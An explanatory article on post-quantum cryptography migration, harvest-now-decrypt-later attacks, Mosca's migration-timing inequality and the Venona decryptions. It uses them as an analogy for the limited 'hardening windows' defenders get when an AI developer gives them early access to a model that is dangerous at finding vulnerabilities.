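# Post-quantum cryptography migration and harvest-now-decrypt-later as an analogy for hardening windows

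## Public-key encryption, quantum computers and the idea of a hardening window

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. Governments and companies are replacing the public-key cryptography behind almost every secure internet connection with these methods, because a large enough quantum computer would break it. As far as anyone knows, no such machine exists. The work is still urgent, partly because it takes many years and partly because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

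The mathematical warning that quantum computers could break public-key encryption dates from 1994, so the migration offers more than three decades of evidence on how a society prepares for a dangerous capability it can see coming. AI developers have recently begun to create shorter versions of this situation when they find that a new model is dangerous and let defenders use it before most other people can. How useful the comparison is depends a good deal on exactly what a quantum computer would break.

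### Symmetric and public-key cryptography

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long. Symmetric ciphers are fast, and computers use them to encrypt most of the data in disks, video calls and bank transfers. Their weakness is that both parties need the key before they can start, and a browser has no shared key with an online shop it has never visited.

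Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this problem with a pair of linked keys. The owner publishes one key for anyone to use and keeps the other private. Security depends on how hard it is to work out the private key from the public one. The method has two uses.

One job of public-key cryptography is key establishment, in which two parties agree on a secret key. The classic method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, can be done by hand with small numbers. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. Alice picks a secret exponent, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 17. Bob does the same with his secret exponent, 3, and sends Alice 10. Alice then raises 10 to the power 7, Bob raises 17 to the power 3, and each divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10,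 but needs one of the secret exponents to compute 14. Finding the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem. It takes a minute with numbers this small, but no known method on an ordinary computer can do it in any useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Most modern systems run the same exchange on elliptic curves, a different kind of arithmetic that gives the same protection with much shorter keys.

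The other job is making digital signatures, which prove who sent or approved something. The signer computes a value from the message and the private key, and anyone who holds the public key can check it. Phones check signatures before they install software updates, and browsers check them to make sure what looks like a bank's website belongs to the bank.

In an ordinary visit to a website, the server proves its identity with a signature, and the browser and server establish a fresh key, all within a fraction of a second. A symmetric cipher such as AES then encrypts everything they send each other.

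A break would affect key establishment and signatures differently. If someone recorded a session in 2026, a break in key establishment in 2040 would expose its secrets, which may still be worth knowing. Forging a signature requires the breaking machine to exist at the time, so a forger in 2040 cannot impersonate a bank in a session from 2026. However, a power-plant controller that still trusts its 2026 signing key in 2040 will accept an update forged that year. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order issued in June, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most sensitive systems to PQC for key establishment, and a year longer for signatures. These dates are consistent with the difference in risk, though the order gives no reason for the gap.

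### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Nearly all the public-key cryptography in use before the migration relies on the difficulty of either factoring large numbers or computing discrete logarithms. The widely used RSA system depends on factoring. An RSA public key contains a very large number that the owner made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can compute the private key.

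Peter Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gave efficient methods for both problems. Shor, then at AT&T Research, had presented a first version in November 1994. "Efficient" here means that the number of steps grows as a polynomial in the number of digits. If the steps grow with the cube of the key's length, for example, doubling the length makes the attack only eight times as long. Lengthening the keys is the normal remedy when computers get faster, but it helps very little against Shor's algorithm.

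The factoring method finds the period of a repeating sequence and uses it to work out the factors. To factor 15, we can pick another number, such as 7, and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, which are the factors. The method also works for large numbers, though it may take a few tries with different starting numbers. But for numbers as large as those used in cryptography, the period is extremely long, and nobody knows a quick way to find it on an ordinary computer.

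A quantum computer can find the period. Its memory can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of many values at once, and Shor's algorithm uses this to compute the powers for a whole range of exponents together. Measuring the memory at that point would be useless, because it would return just one value and destroy the rest. The algorithm therefore first applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the weights on unhelpful values largely cancel while the weights on values that carry information about the period reinforce one another. A measurement then yields, with good probability, a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period. The speed-up depends heavily on the structure of the problem because it relies on this cancellation, which popular accounts often omit when they describe a quantum computer as trying every key at once.

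A similar procedure solves discrete logarithms, including the elliptic-curve kind, so a single algorithm breaks the methods most of the internet has used for both key establishment and signatures. Shor could not say when a machine able to run it would exist. He wrote that nobody then knew how to build a quantum computer, and that errors from contact with the environment and from imprecise operations would get worse as machines grew, so it might be possible to build small machines but not large ones.

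### Why symmetric ciphers largely survive

AES has no known repeating pattern for a quantum computer to exploit in this way. The best-known quantum attack on it uses Grover's algorithm, a general search method. Sarah D. (2024), in *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery*, a talk from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described it as a square-root speed-up over trying every key. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, whose square root is $2^{64}$, which sounds within reach. This is why people often say that quantum computers halve the strength of every key and that everybody should double the length.

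In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains why Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, does not make these keys practical to break. Its steps have to run one after another, and the $2^{64}$ steps needed to find a 128-bit key would take hundreds of thousands of years. An attacker would have to split the search among many machines, which reduces the speed-up. Splitting a key search among $2^{16}$ ordinary computers cuts each one's work by a factor of $2^{16}$, but with the same number of quantum computers the factor is only $2^{8}$, so the total work goes up.

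Valsorda then estimated the scale of the attack, assuming in the attacker's favor a fast quantum machine that runs for ten years without faults. Breaking one AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits in parallel, each with 724 error-corrected qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). That is about $2^{78}$ times as much work as breaking a standard 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of a billion, the attack would still be impractical. Standards bodies agree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines its lowest category of post-quantum security by the difficulty of breaking AES-128, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security still recommends AES-128 for new systems.

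The word "largely" is still needed because these estimates assume that nobody finds a flaw in AES itself, and people keep looking, now with help from AI. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, from the AI developer Anthropic, reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to find a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The result affected no system in production.

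Because AES survives quantum attacks, engineers can leave the symmetric parts of their systems alone. But an attacker who recovers the key from a conversation's opening exchange can decrypt the rest, however strong the cipher.

### The machine and the replacement

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is one large and reliable enough to break today's public-key cryptography. In the interview *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, NIST mathematician Andrew Regenscheid called existing machines much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography. Experts disagree widely about when a CRQC might appear. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, updated on 4 December 2026, some think 2030 is possible, many expect it to take 15 to 20 years, and others expect 30 or more.

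PQC needs no quantum hardware, unlike quantum cryptography, which uses special equipment to send keys as quantum particles. It replaces factoring and discrete logarithms with problems on which quantum computers have no known large advantage. According to NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, the first algorithms NIST chose are based on structured lattices and hash functions. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard task is, roughly, to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. Hash functions scramble data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. In August 2024 NIST published its principal standards, of which the main lattice-based ones are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures.

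Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, for quantum computers or for ordinary ones. Around the start of December 2026, Anthropic published a method, found by its AI models, that weakens the mathematics behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported Anthropic's view that the method poses no practical break, though the company now has somewhat less confidence in the two standards over the long run. The US National Security Agency (NSA) responded by pressing for a faster migration to those same standards and for more cryptographic agility, meaning the ability to swap algorithms with little disruption. Migration still makes sense because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could completely break the older algorithms using a known method, while the new ones have lost some security margin. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity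 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Much of the hurry to migrate comes from harvest now, decrypt later (HNDL), in which an attacker records encrypted data today to decrypt it once the means exist. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

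### The hardening window

A hardening window is the period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability reaches attackers. For public-key cryptography, the window opened with Shor's result and will close when a hostile party has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). In AI, a frontier developer can open a window on purpose by giving defenders first access to a new model it has found to be dangerous, for example because the model is very good at finding software flaws.

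Anthropic opened a hardening window in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of large technology and security companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, forecast that models of this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. If that is right, the whole window would last seven to fourteen months.

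The two stories are now connected. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports, citing the NSA, that AI developers disclosed their cryptographic discoveries privately before the public warnings. American, British and Australian agencies then joined eight technology companies in calling for faster adoption of PQC. The time between the private disclosures and the public warnings was a small hardening window for cryptography.

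The analogy compares the migration to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) with the patching and rebuilding that defenders must do while few actors have a new AI capability. It raises the question of how fast a society can harden its systems after a warning. The cryptographic case is useful because the warning was public, the experts mostly agreed about the mathematics, and the remedy was largely to replace one piece of software or hardware with another. If the work still took decades, a window of about a year looks short.

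Attackers who record encrypted traffic before the hardening is done can't read it until a CRQC exists. In the AI case, they might steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the theft itself could close the window early.

This argument rests on one historical case, so it is unclear how much of the migration's slowness comes from cryptography being embedded in so many other systems, how much from the years that standards take, and how much from the lack of any date for the threat. Defenders might move much faster against an AI model that already exists and can help with the repairs than engineers did against a quantum computer that many of them doubted anyone would build.

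## How recorded traffic could be decrypted years later

In a harvest-now, decrypt-later attack, the attacker needs a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) only to decrypt the recorded traffic. Existing equipment is enough to access a link and to copy and store the traffic. In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) tested the full attack on a system in Madrid, with a stand-in for the quantum step, and estimated what the storage would cost.

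### From a tapped link to readable text

Suppose a clinic sends a patient's file to a hospital over an ordinary connection secured by TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. To record the traffic, an attacker first needs access to some point along the route, such as a tap on a fiber-optic cable, a cooperative internet provider or a foothold in a data center. A passive tap only copies the signal, so it raises no alarm at either end and leaves no trace for investigators.

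The attacker then records the connection. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, a connection opens with a short exchange called the handshake. The two machines send each other one-time public values unencrypted, just as Alice and Bob sent each other 17 and 10, and then encrypt nearly everything that follows. Both machines compute their keys partly from a hash of every byte in the handshake, so discarding even a few bytes that look useless would make the recording permanently unreadable. The handshake takes only about 2 kilobytes.

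The attacker can't read the recorded traffic yet, but can see the addresses of both machines, the size and timing of the messages, and usually the name of the site, which the browser sends unencrypted. That is enough to choose what to store, for example keeping a hospital's traffic and discarding a streamed film. The handshake also shows which key-exchange method the two sides chose, so the attacker can discard any session that PQC already protects. A newer option called Encrypted Client Hello hides the site's name, but it helps only when many sites share the same addresses, because otherwise the address identifies the site.

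Good ciphertext looks like random noise, so the attacker can't shrink the archive by compressing or deduplicating it. But the attacker can keep it on magnetic tape for more than 50 years using almost no electricity.

Once a CRQC exists, the attacker can use it to run Shor's algorithm on one of the two public values from the handshake and recover the matching one-time private key. Either private key is enough to compute the shared secret. For example, someone who learned Alice's secret exponent, 7, could raise Bob's public value, 10, to that power, divide by 23 and take the remainder, 14, which is the shared secret, without learning Bob's exponent. An ordinary computer can then run the shared secret and the recorded handshake through the same published steps that the two machines used, obtain the session keys and decrypt the file.

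Blanco-Romero and colleagues checked each step in this chain for hidden obstacles. They simulated the quantum step by altering two widely used open-source programs, OpenSSL and OpenSSH, to write out the private keys that a CRQC would compute. Their attack software had to rebuild all the session keys from only the recorded packets and these private keys. They compared the rebuilt keys byte by byte with the true ones, then decrypted the data. The attack worked against TLS 1.3 and an old mode of its predecessor, TLS 1.2. It also worked against QUIC, a newer transport protocol that carries a TLS 1.3 handshake, and SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The packets never left the test computer, so none were lost, as some would be at a real tap. The experiment also does not show how hard the quantum step itself will be.

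### One key for every session, or one key each

The researchers attacked TLS 1.2 in a mode called RSA key transport. In this mode, the browser generates a random secret, encrypts it with the server's long-term RSA public key and sends it to the server, and both sides derive the session keys from it. A server may keep the same RSA key for years, and anyone who obtains the private key can decrypt every recorded session that used it. A CRQC would need to break only one public key, which the server sends to anyone who connects. Someone who steals the private key from the server can decrypt the same sessions without a quantum computer.

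Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals a server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt past sessions. TLS gets this property from one-time Diffie-Hellman keys. Both sides generate new secret exponents for each session and delete them afterward, and the server uses its long-term key only to prove its identity. TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key transport. According to Blanco-Romero and colleagues, the network company Cloudflare has reported TLS 1.3 on more than 93% of its connections.

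Deleting the exponents prevents a thief from stealing them later, but a CRQC can recalculate an exponent from the public value in the recording. Each calculation decrypts only the session that used that exponent. An attacker with recordings of a million visits to one server needs a million quantum computations if the server used one-time keys, but only one if it used RSA key transport.

| Protocol and mode | Does a stolen server key open old sessions? | What one quantum computation opens |
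|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2, RSA key transport | Yes | Every session under that server key |
| TLS 1.2, one-time keys | No | One session |
| TLS 1.3 and QUIC | No | One session, plus "early data" in visits resumed from it |
| SSH | No | The traffic up to the next key exchange |

Early data lets a browser returning to a site send its first request without waiting for a new key exchange, using a key that both sides derived from the earlier visit. Anyone who breaks the earlier session can therefore read those requests too, through a whole chain of return visits. A site can switch the feature off, but returning visitors then wait for one extra round trip.

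### What storage costs, and what the estimate leaves out

The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimates that fixed and mobile broadband connections carried about 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) in 2025. At a commercial cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year, Blanco-Romero and colleagues calculate that storing 1% of this traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year and storing all of it about $107 billion. They call the first sum a rounding error for a leading state and say the second is well within the largest defense budgets.

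The first judgment is better supported than the second, because an archive grows. If traffic and prices stayed level for ten years, the attacker would pay to store the first year's harvest ten times, the second year's nine times and so on, or 55 payments in all. That comes to about $59 billion for 1% of traffic and almost $6 trillion for all of it. The researchers' simulation, which lets traffic grow and prices vary, gives between $10 billion and $100 billion for 1%.

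A state that buys its own tape pays a one-time price of about $5.25 per terabyte. Storing 1% of a year's internet traffic would therefore cost roughly $460 million, and storing all of it $46 billion, before drives, buildings and staff. Recording everything would also use, every year, almost five times the 1.8 zettabytes that China set as its national storage target for 2025. A rich attacker can afford to record selectively for decades, but recording the whole internet looks infeasible.

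The researchers' largest omission is the cost of access, which they excluded because it depends so heavily on the attacker's position. One percent of the world's traffic is 88 exabytes a year (an exabyte is a million terabytes). That is more than the 68 exabytes that DE-CIX, a company that runs internet exchanges, reported for its worldwide operations in 2024. Even this small harvest therefore requires tapping many links or having partners who carry a lot of traffic. Some governments can order companies to help. Russia's Yarovaya law, for example, shifts the cost of collection onto the country's internet providers.

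When Blanco-Romero and colleagues describe storage as economically trivial, they mean for an attacker who can already intercept the traffic. That requirement probably limits large-scale recording to a few states, though a criminal group with access to one company's network could still record that company's traffic. The estimate also doesn't include a price for time on the quantum computer.

### Changing keys in mid-session

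Defenders who can't yet switch to PQC can still make the second half of the attack more expensive. In SSH, the two sides can run a completely new Diffie-Hellman exchange in the middle of a session, a step known as rekeying. The attacker must then run Shor's algorithm separately for each stretch of traffic. Let $P$ be the length of the session, $L$ the amount the attacker wants, counted from the beginning, and $R$ the amount that passes between exchanges. The number of quantum computations is

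$$E = \left\lceil \frac{\min(L, P)}{R} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues set OpenSSH to change keys every 64 kilobytes. In practice, about twice that much data passed between exchanges, and a 5-megabyte transfer used 37 keys. Traffic rose by 2.1%. Each new exchange added 2 to 3 kilobytes and a brief calculation for the two parties, while an attacker would need another full run on a very scarce quantum computer to break the new key. If a run took one hour, which is faster than the estimates the researchers cite, decrypting the whole transfer would take 37 hours instead of one.

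Padding, in which the sender adds meaningless zeros to make the recording larger, has no such advantage, because the defender pays to transmit every extra byte and the attacker stores it on cheap tape. Longer elliptic-curve keys work more like rekeying, since each quantum run takes longer and the defender sends hardly any more data.

Rekeying does little against an attacker who wants only the password sent at the start of a session. If the password lies within the first 4 kilobytes and the first key change comes much later, $E$ is 1 and none of the key changes protect the password.

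Most web traffic can't use this method. TLS 1.3 has a function called KeyUpdate, but it computes each new key from the previous one by a fixed formula, so anyone who breaks the handshake can compute every later key. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains these protocols, have drafted a version with fresh key exchanges for TLS and QUIC, but nobody had begun to deploy it as of March 2026. Rekeying makes decryption take more work, but only PQC is designed to prevent a CRQC from decrypting recorded traffic, and it protects only what people send after they switch.

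### The evidence that anyone does this

States certainly intercept internet traffic on a large scale. The NSA's partly declassified *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) govern upstream collection, in which the agency takes communications from the internet's backbone. The agency may normally keep this raw material for five years after the legal certification behind it expires. The program aims at chosen foreign targets, and staff must destroy messages that merely mention a target. It is good evidence that a state can reach backbone traffic and pick out what it wants, but not that a state records traffic wholesale.

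Some of the other cases people cite are weaker evidence of harvesting. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a wrong announcement can divert traffic. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes two such diversions as consistent with harvesting. In June 2019, a Swiss data center operator leaked more than 70,000 routes, and traffic for large European mobile networks flowed through China Telecom for over two hours. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom announced more than 8,000 address blocks, some of them belonging to Google and Amazon, for about an hour.

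A configuration mistake can have the same effect as a deliberate diversion. Diverting traffic is also a poor way to harvest it in secret, because network engineers everywhere can see the diversion. These incidents show how easily traffic can end up in the wrong country, but they are weak evidence of anyone's plans.

Officials have mostly been cautious about saying that harvesting is happening. Mothukuri and Parizi report that joint guidance from the NSA, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warns that adversaries "may be" harvesting. The White House order of June 2026 refers to "the risk of adversaries collecting United States information now". But the NSA statement that DiMolfetta reported says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications.

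Mothukuri and Parizi attribute the caution to secrecy about intelligence. They may be right, but agencies without proof would write the same way. The NSA makes a firmer claim and may have seen secret evidence for it, but it also wants everyone to migrate faster, and outsiders can't check the claim. Collecting encrypted traffic also doesn't prove an intention to decrypt it with a quantum computer, because intelligence services can use ciphertext to study who talks to whom, or keep it in the hope of stealing a key.

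The best documentary evidence of intent to store traffic first and decrypt it later comes from the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, which Congress passed in December 2014, intelligence agencies must generally delete private messages within five years if they collected them without a court order or similar process. They may keep a message longer if it "is enciphered".

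A declassified NSA schedule for disposing of records lets the agency keep some intercepted traffic for as long as it might be useful in codebreaking research, with a review every five years. Neither the schedule nor the law allowing such retention mentions quantum computers, but they show that at least one agency normally keeps ciphertext in the hope of breaking it later. The evidence is fullest for the United States, whose officials are issuing the warnings about other countries.

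No public document shows an agency storing traffic specifically to decrypt it later with a quantum computer. An agency doing this would want to keep it secret, so the lack of direct proof is only weak evidence against the practice.

### Venona

In the 1940s, American codebreakers read stored messages years after they were sent, in a program later named Venona. According to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* (2017), the US government began copying international cables when the Second World War started in 1939. Soviet missions in America sent their enciphered telegrams over commercial telegraph lines, and thousands piled up in Army offices. Nobody studied them until February 1943.

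*Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a documentary history from the CIA and the NSA, traces the decision to Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence, who feared that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher weeks earlier, began by sorting the backlog at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking center in Virginia.

A Soviet clerk first replaced each word or phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook, then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver had. No computer, however powerful, can break a one-time pad that is used only once. But for a few months in early 1942, under the strain of the war, the Soviet printers duplicated more than 35,000 pages of random digits and bound the copies into different pads.

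A duplicate page is dangerous because the random digits cancel. Suppose two clerks encipher the code numbers 4821 and 3057 with the same random group, 6394, adding digit by digit without carrying. They send 0115 and 9341. A codebreaker who subtracts the second from the first without borrowing gets 1874, the same result as subtracting the original code numbers that way. The codebreaker can then start guessing at pairs of words that fit.

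Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found the duplication in trade messages in the autumn of 1943. According to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), Meredith Gardner did not extract the first phrase from a KGB message until July 1946. That December, Gardner broke into a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project. Analysts could not break into the 1942 and 1943 messages until 1953. The work helped the FBI identify the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949 and Julius Rosenberg in 1950, and continued until October 1980.

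How much the analysts could read depended on how often the Soviets had reused a one-time pad page. Of the messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, they could read 1.8% for 1942, 15% for 1943 and 49% for 1944. They translated about 3,000 messages, and most of what the Army had collected was never decrypted.

The Soviets found out from William Weisband, their agent inside Arlington Hall, and from Kim Philby, their British agent, who received summaries of the translations. But according to the NSA history, they "could not, at any rate, get the messages back."

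Venona is a weaker precedent for harvest-now-decrypt-later than people sometimes suggest, because it depended on the misuse of keys rather than on a new machine. The Army collected telegrams for years before the Soviets made the mistake that let it read some of them, and it could easily have ended up with nothing readable. Someone who records key exchanges today already knows which algorithm will break them and lacks only a quantum computer large enough to run it. Shor's algorithm also works on keys that were used correctly, so no user has to make a mistake.

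### How much an archive would be worth

Even if recorded traffic can be decrypted later, the strongest reason to doubt that harvesting matters much is the quantum computing time it would take. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that breaking one standard elliptic-curve key would take hours to days. At an optimistic one hour per key, a single machine would break 8,760 keys a year. They also estimate that the world opens about ten trillion sessions a day, so harvesting 1% of them would collect about a hundred billion. One machine would need more than ten million years to break the keys from a single day's harvest.

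The attacker would therefore have to choose which sessions to decrypt based on little more than their addresses and sizes, and would often choose badly. Much of the decrypted data would be stale, because passwords change and login cookies expire. The quantum computer's owner would also want to use it on current traffic. And a spy agency that wants a particular ministry's files can often break into the ministry's computers and read them now.

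This is a good argument against a foreign power reading everybody's old email, but a much weaker one against a narrow harvest. A ministry with its own network addresses stands out, so the attacker would have a good idea of which traffic to choose. Venona changed the history of the Cold War with about 3,000 messages, and one machine taking an hour per key could decrypt almost three times as many sessions in its first year. The argument from quantum time also fails for any server that used RSA key transport, since one run of the machine exposes every session recorded under that key. The time per key may also fall, as estimates of the machine's size already have. Hacking a computer can leave evidence and yields only what is still stored there, whereas a recording survives after the owner has deleted the file.

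How long data stays sensitive depends on its type. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite lifetimes of 25 to 50 years for health records and more than 25 years for classified communications. Genetic data stays sensitive for at least as long as the person lives, and it can be used to learn about their children. A collector may not know in advance which secrets will last. For example, Clarke wanted early warning of a separate peace, but the stored telegrams turned out to reveal many spies.

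So the sensible response depends on who owns the data. A shop that protects login cookies can probably wait for its suppliers to upgrade. A hospital or a foreign ministry cannot protect sessions that someone has already recorded. Whether it can protect future sessions in time depends on how long they must stay secret, how long its migration takes and when a CRQC arrives. The cryptographer Michele Mosca combined these three quantities in an inequality.

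## When delay exposes data: the arithmetic of migration time

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems built to keep long-term secrets must migrate sooner than others. The confidentiality lifetime, $x$, is how many years the data must stay secret. The migration time, $y$, is how many years an organization needs to deploy PQC everywhere it is needed. The threat arrival, $z$, is how many years remain until an attacker has a CRQC. If $x + y > z$, some secrets will be exposed before their confidentiality lifetime ends. Mosca's 2016 slides, *The quantum threat to cryptography*, credit the rule to a 2013 workshop at ETSI, a European standards body. They call it a "theorem", in quotation marks, and give its conclusion as "then worry".

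### Which traffic the attacker can use

Suppose an organization starts migrating today, in year 0, and finishes in year $y$. Until then it sends its traffic under the old encryption, and someone records all of it. A message sent in year $t$ must stay secret until year $t + x$. The attacker can read it from year $z$, so the secret comes out too early if

$$t + x > z.$$

Only messages sent after year $z - x$ will still need to be secret when the machine arrives. PQC protects anything sent after year $y$, so the exposed traffic runs from year $z - x$ to year $y$. Traffic is exposed only if $z - x < y$, which rearranges to Mosca's inequality, $x + y > z$.

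This stretch of traffic is $x + y - z$ years long, so an attacker could read that many years of traffic while it still mattered.

Suppose migration takes ten years and the machine also arrives in ten years, so $y$ and $z$ are both 10. Ten years is the short end of the historical range. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) report that going from a standardized algorithm to its full integration has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

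If a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, its traffic from year −15 to year 10 is exposed. That includes the past 15 years of traffic and everything it sends during the migration. A company whose plans go stale after three years has only its traffic from year 7 to year 10 exposed.

If both organizations finished migrating in seven years, the company would have no exposed traffic, while the hospital would still have 22 years of it. To protect everything, the hospital would have had to finish by 2011, but NIST did not publish its main standards until 2024. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) makes the same point by treating $z - x$ as the effective deadline, which has already passed for the longest-lived secrets. The hospital should still hurry, because each year it saves protects one more year of traffic.

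The hospital also loses more secrecy than the company. A record the hospital sends today should stay secret for 25 years but does so for only ten, while a plan the company sends in year 8 should stay secret for three years but does so for two.

Engineers often don't know $x$, because one connection may carry both a lunch order and a medical diagnosis. In spring 2026, *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) responded to two new papers on quantum attacks that need fewer resources, and to Google cryptographers' 2029 deadline, by treating a machine within about three years as a serious possibility. If $z$ is 3, even data that must stay secret for only three years is exposed from the day it is sent. Valsorda advised that software warn users about any key exchange without PQC, because it is very hard to make sure that every secret on a connection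 will expire within three years.

### Signatures and other defenses against live attack

Harvesting is unusual because the theft and the harm can be decades apart. As Mothukuri and Parizi point out, most threat models assume that an attacker who finds a weakness can use it right away. Forgery fits that usual pattern, because the forger needs a working machine at the time. How long the signed data must stay secret makes no difference, so $x$ drops out and the test becomes

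$$y > z.$$

If the migration time $y$ is longer than $z$, the time until quantum computers can break current cryptography, the harm runs from year $z$ to year $y$. In *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, Mosca (2017) separated this test from the one that also counts $x$, the number of years data must stay secret. An organization can't provide the secrecy it promised if $x + y > z$, and its systems "will collapse in Z years with no quick fix" if $y > z$.

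With $y$ and $z$ both at 10, the hospital finishes migrating its signatures just in time, but 25 years of its traffic are exposed. This is a good reason to migrate key establishment first, although signatures may need a much longer $y$. According to *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN*, a 2026 framework for corporate networks, certificates, device firmware and the keys built into hardware may all have to change together. Suppose the company with three-year secrets needs five years to migrate key establishment and twelve to migrate signatures. Its traffic is safe, because 3 + 5 is less than 10, but for two years anyone with the machine could forge its software updates.

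Valsorda was drafting an article advising engineers to migrate key exchange immediately and take their time over signatures, which are much larger under PQC and fit badly into existing protocols. Valsorda thought a deadline of 2029 instead of 2035 made that advice wrong because it left no time to spare. Mosca's 2017 slides warn, however, that rushing a migration is expensive and leads to vulnerable implementations.

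Cryptocurrencies are a clear case of the live test, since signatures authorize payments. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) adds the delay before Bitcoin and Ethereum start migrating to the time the migration takes, and compares the total with the time until the machine arrives. It calls this Mosca's rule, though it replaces the confidentiality lifetime with a starting delay. Networks that start in 2026 finish around 2029 to 2031, years ahead of a machine in 2035. The only scenario that fails combines a start around 2033 with an early machine, so the paper concludes that slow governance is a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty. That conclusion depends heavily on $z$, because a machine in 2029 would arrive before most of the migrations begun in 2026 had finished.

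Some old signatures have to stay trustworthy for years, such as those on an audit log that a court may examine much later. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes a "harvest-now, forge-later" attack, in which someone copies the public log and eventually forges entries that look equally valid. An auditor could then no longer tell who signed a record, or when. Unlike the owner of intercepted traffic, the log's owner can still wrap the old records in post-quantum protection at any time before a capable quantum computer arrives. The deadline is still $z$, and $x$ only determines which records are worth protecting.

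The live test also applies to software flaws that a new AI model can find. A company is safe if it patches before attackers get a comparable model, no matter how long its data must stay secret.

### What the inequality leaves out

Mosca's rule gives a yes-or-no warning from three point estimates: how long data must stay secret ($x$), how long migration takes ($y$), and how long it will be until a quantum computer can break the current encryption ($z$). When $y$ and $z$ are equal, any positive $x$ triggers the warning, so a shop with one-week secrets gets the same warning as a foreign ministry. An organization that needs six years to migrate and has three-year secrets gets a warning if $z$ is 8 years but not if it is 10, and nobody can tell which value is right.

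In his slides, Mosca gives probabilities rather than a date. His 2015 estimate was a one in seven chance that a machine would break 2048-bit RSA by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. He also recommends estimating $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately for each kind of data and each business function, which partly answers the complaint about shops and ministries.

*GAUGE* (2026) extends Mosca's inequality to cases where the arrival date of a code-breaking quantum computer is uncertain. Under its assumptions, an organization that can migrate now or wait should migrate once the estimated odds of such a machine pass a threshold. If the date is certain, the threshold becomes Mosca's inequality. The paper adds that any published deadline rests on an unstated assumption about the odds. For example, banning the old algorithms from 2035 protects secrets that must last 25 years, if sent up to the last day,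 only if no machine arrives before 2060.

Another objection, from Blanco-Romero and colleagues, is that the rule ignores what an attacker must spend and can't distinguish a protocol that needs one quantum computation per session from one where a single computation exposes every session. The rule also omits the defender's costs, so it doesn't help a security team with a hundred jobs to do decide which system to migrate first, or whether to do that before fixing an ordinary vulnerability that a hacker could exploit tomorrow.

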